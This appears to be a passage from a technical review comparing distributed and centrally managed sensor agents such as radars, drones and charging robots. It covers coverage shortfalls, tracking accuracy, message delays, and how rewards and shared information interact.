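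Each agent is also a smaller part of a larger team, so its absence lowers average coverage less. If switching off one sensor removes an equal share of the coverage, the shortfalls correspond to one sensor being off for 18% of the time in the team of three and 22% in the team of six. By this rough estimate, the queue for the charger was no shorter in the larger team. According to the paper, coverage dropped sharply whenever several of the six agents competed for the charger. For a network that has to catch an intruder at any moment, those drops may matter more than the average.

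In the other studies, the number of agents alone is a poor guide to the shortfall, because the effect of adding agents depends on what they change. The frequency-sharing radars lost no more per radar in a network of four than in a network of two. Extra drones probably helped the search in Valianti and colleagues' study, but the robots that chose in sequence had to wait longer when there were more of them.

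### The strength of the central baseline

A manager with all the sensors' information and unlimited time to plan can always do at least as well as independent sensors, because it could order each sensor to do what it would have done on its own. If the shortfall is below zero, meaning the independent sensors did better, then the manager lacked information, received it late or used it badly.

In the study of track updates, for example, the radars may together send an average of two updates per interval. The central method polls every radar on whether a target has appeared, left or changed its type of motion. It then picks two radars one after the other, favouring old tracks and accurate measurements. Under the distributed rule, each radar decides for itself and becomes more likely to report when one of its targets has started or stopped turning since its last update. A threshold keeps each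 radar's average within its quota.

For the same use of the radio spectrum, the distributed rule was nearly twice as likely to keep the tracking error below 100 m. The radars have a real advantage in detecting changes first, but the central method was a simple heuristic, and a better one could have made more use of the radars' responses. The distributed radars also relied on the fusion centre, which sent each radar a list of the targets it was nearest to. Without that list, several radars might have reported the same change.

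Howard and colleagues obtained the opposite result when radars had to either transmit or listen. About 20 radars tracked about 30 targets. A central controller learned by trial and error which mode each radar should use, while the distributed rule favoured listening early in a track, when identifying the kind of target helps most. Under both methods, the radars transmitted about 80% of the time. The central controller tracked more accurately when messages arrived without delay, and both methods did better than radars that always transmitted.

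Delays raised the central controller's error about tenfold, though the test was severe. The median delay was one time unit, but at the highest setting a few extremely late messages raised the mean to about 90. Howard and colleagues plotted the effect of delay only for the central controller, so their results don't show how much delay would make it worse than the distributed rule.

In the first table, the shortfall is below 1% in all three comparisons with a central heuristic, but ranges from about zero to 35% in those with an optimum or near-optimum. The strength of the baseline probably explains part of this difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because the agents in the three heuristic comparisons also received plans, bids or lists of targets from others. The results don't show that the 108 satellites cooperated better than the two drones, because the drones' baseline was much harder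 to match.

### Separating the incentive from the information

Two recent studies in the table changed the agents' incentives but not their information, and compared the result with a central optimum. For the rogue-drone defenders, rewarding marginal contribution removed almost three quarters of the shortfall with four drones, but less than a quarter with two. For the fifty devices that decide whether to join a training round, an incentive based on age closed nearly all of the gap. Only the devices were self-interested in the stronger sense of having their own payoffs, and they were training a program rather than sensing.

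The frequency-sharing study is nearly a third case. None of its radars exchanged messages, and those that learned from their rewards did better than those that reacted only to collisions. But the learning rule also differed, so the study doesn't show that the use of the reward alone caused the improvement.

The radar-planning and weather studies do the reverse. They change the sensors' information but not their goal. The other comparisons change several things at once. When Saad and colleagues' radios form groups, they gain both an incentive to cooperate and access to one another's results. At 50 radios, forming groups reduced the average probability of a miss by 88% compared with working alone, but the study cannot show how much of that improvement came from the incentive. In the coverage study, the central plan changed the agents' information, movements and access to the charger.

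Testing one factor at a time can also be misleading because rewards and information depend on each other, as the 10-and-4 example shows. The table gives the network's expected total when both sensors follow the same rule and either cannot see each other or can respond to each other's choices.

| Reward | Others' choices hidden | Others' choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 10 | 10 |
| Marginal contribution | 11.14 | 14 |

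Starting from full credit and no information, better information alone adds nothing, a better reward alone adds 1.14, and both together add 4. Testing information on badly rewarded sensors, or rewards on blind ones, would therefore make the improvement look less useful than it can be. Van der Werk's radars already had a suitable goal, so information could help them a great deal. Valianti and colleagues' defenders already knew roughly where their teammates were, which may be one reason the better reward worked so well for the team of four.
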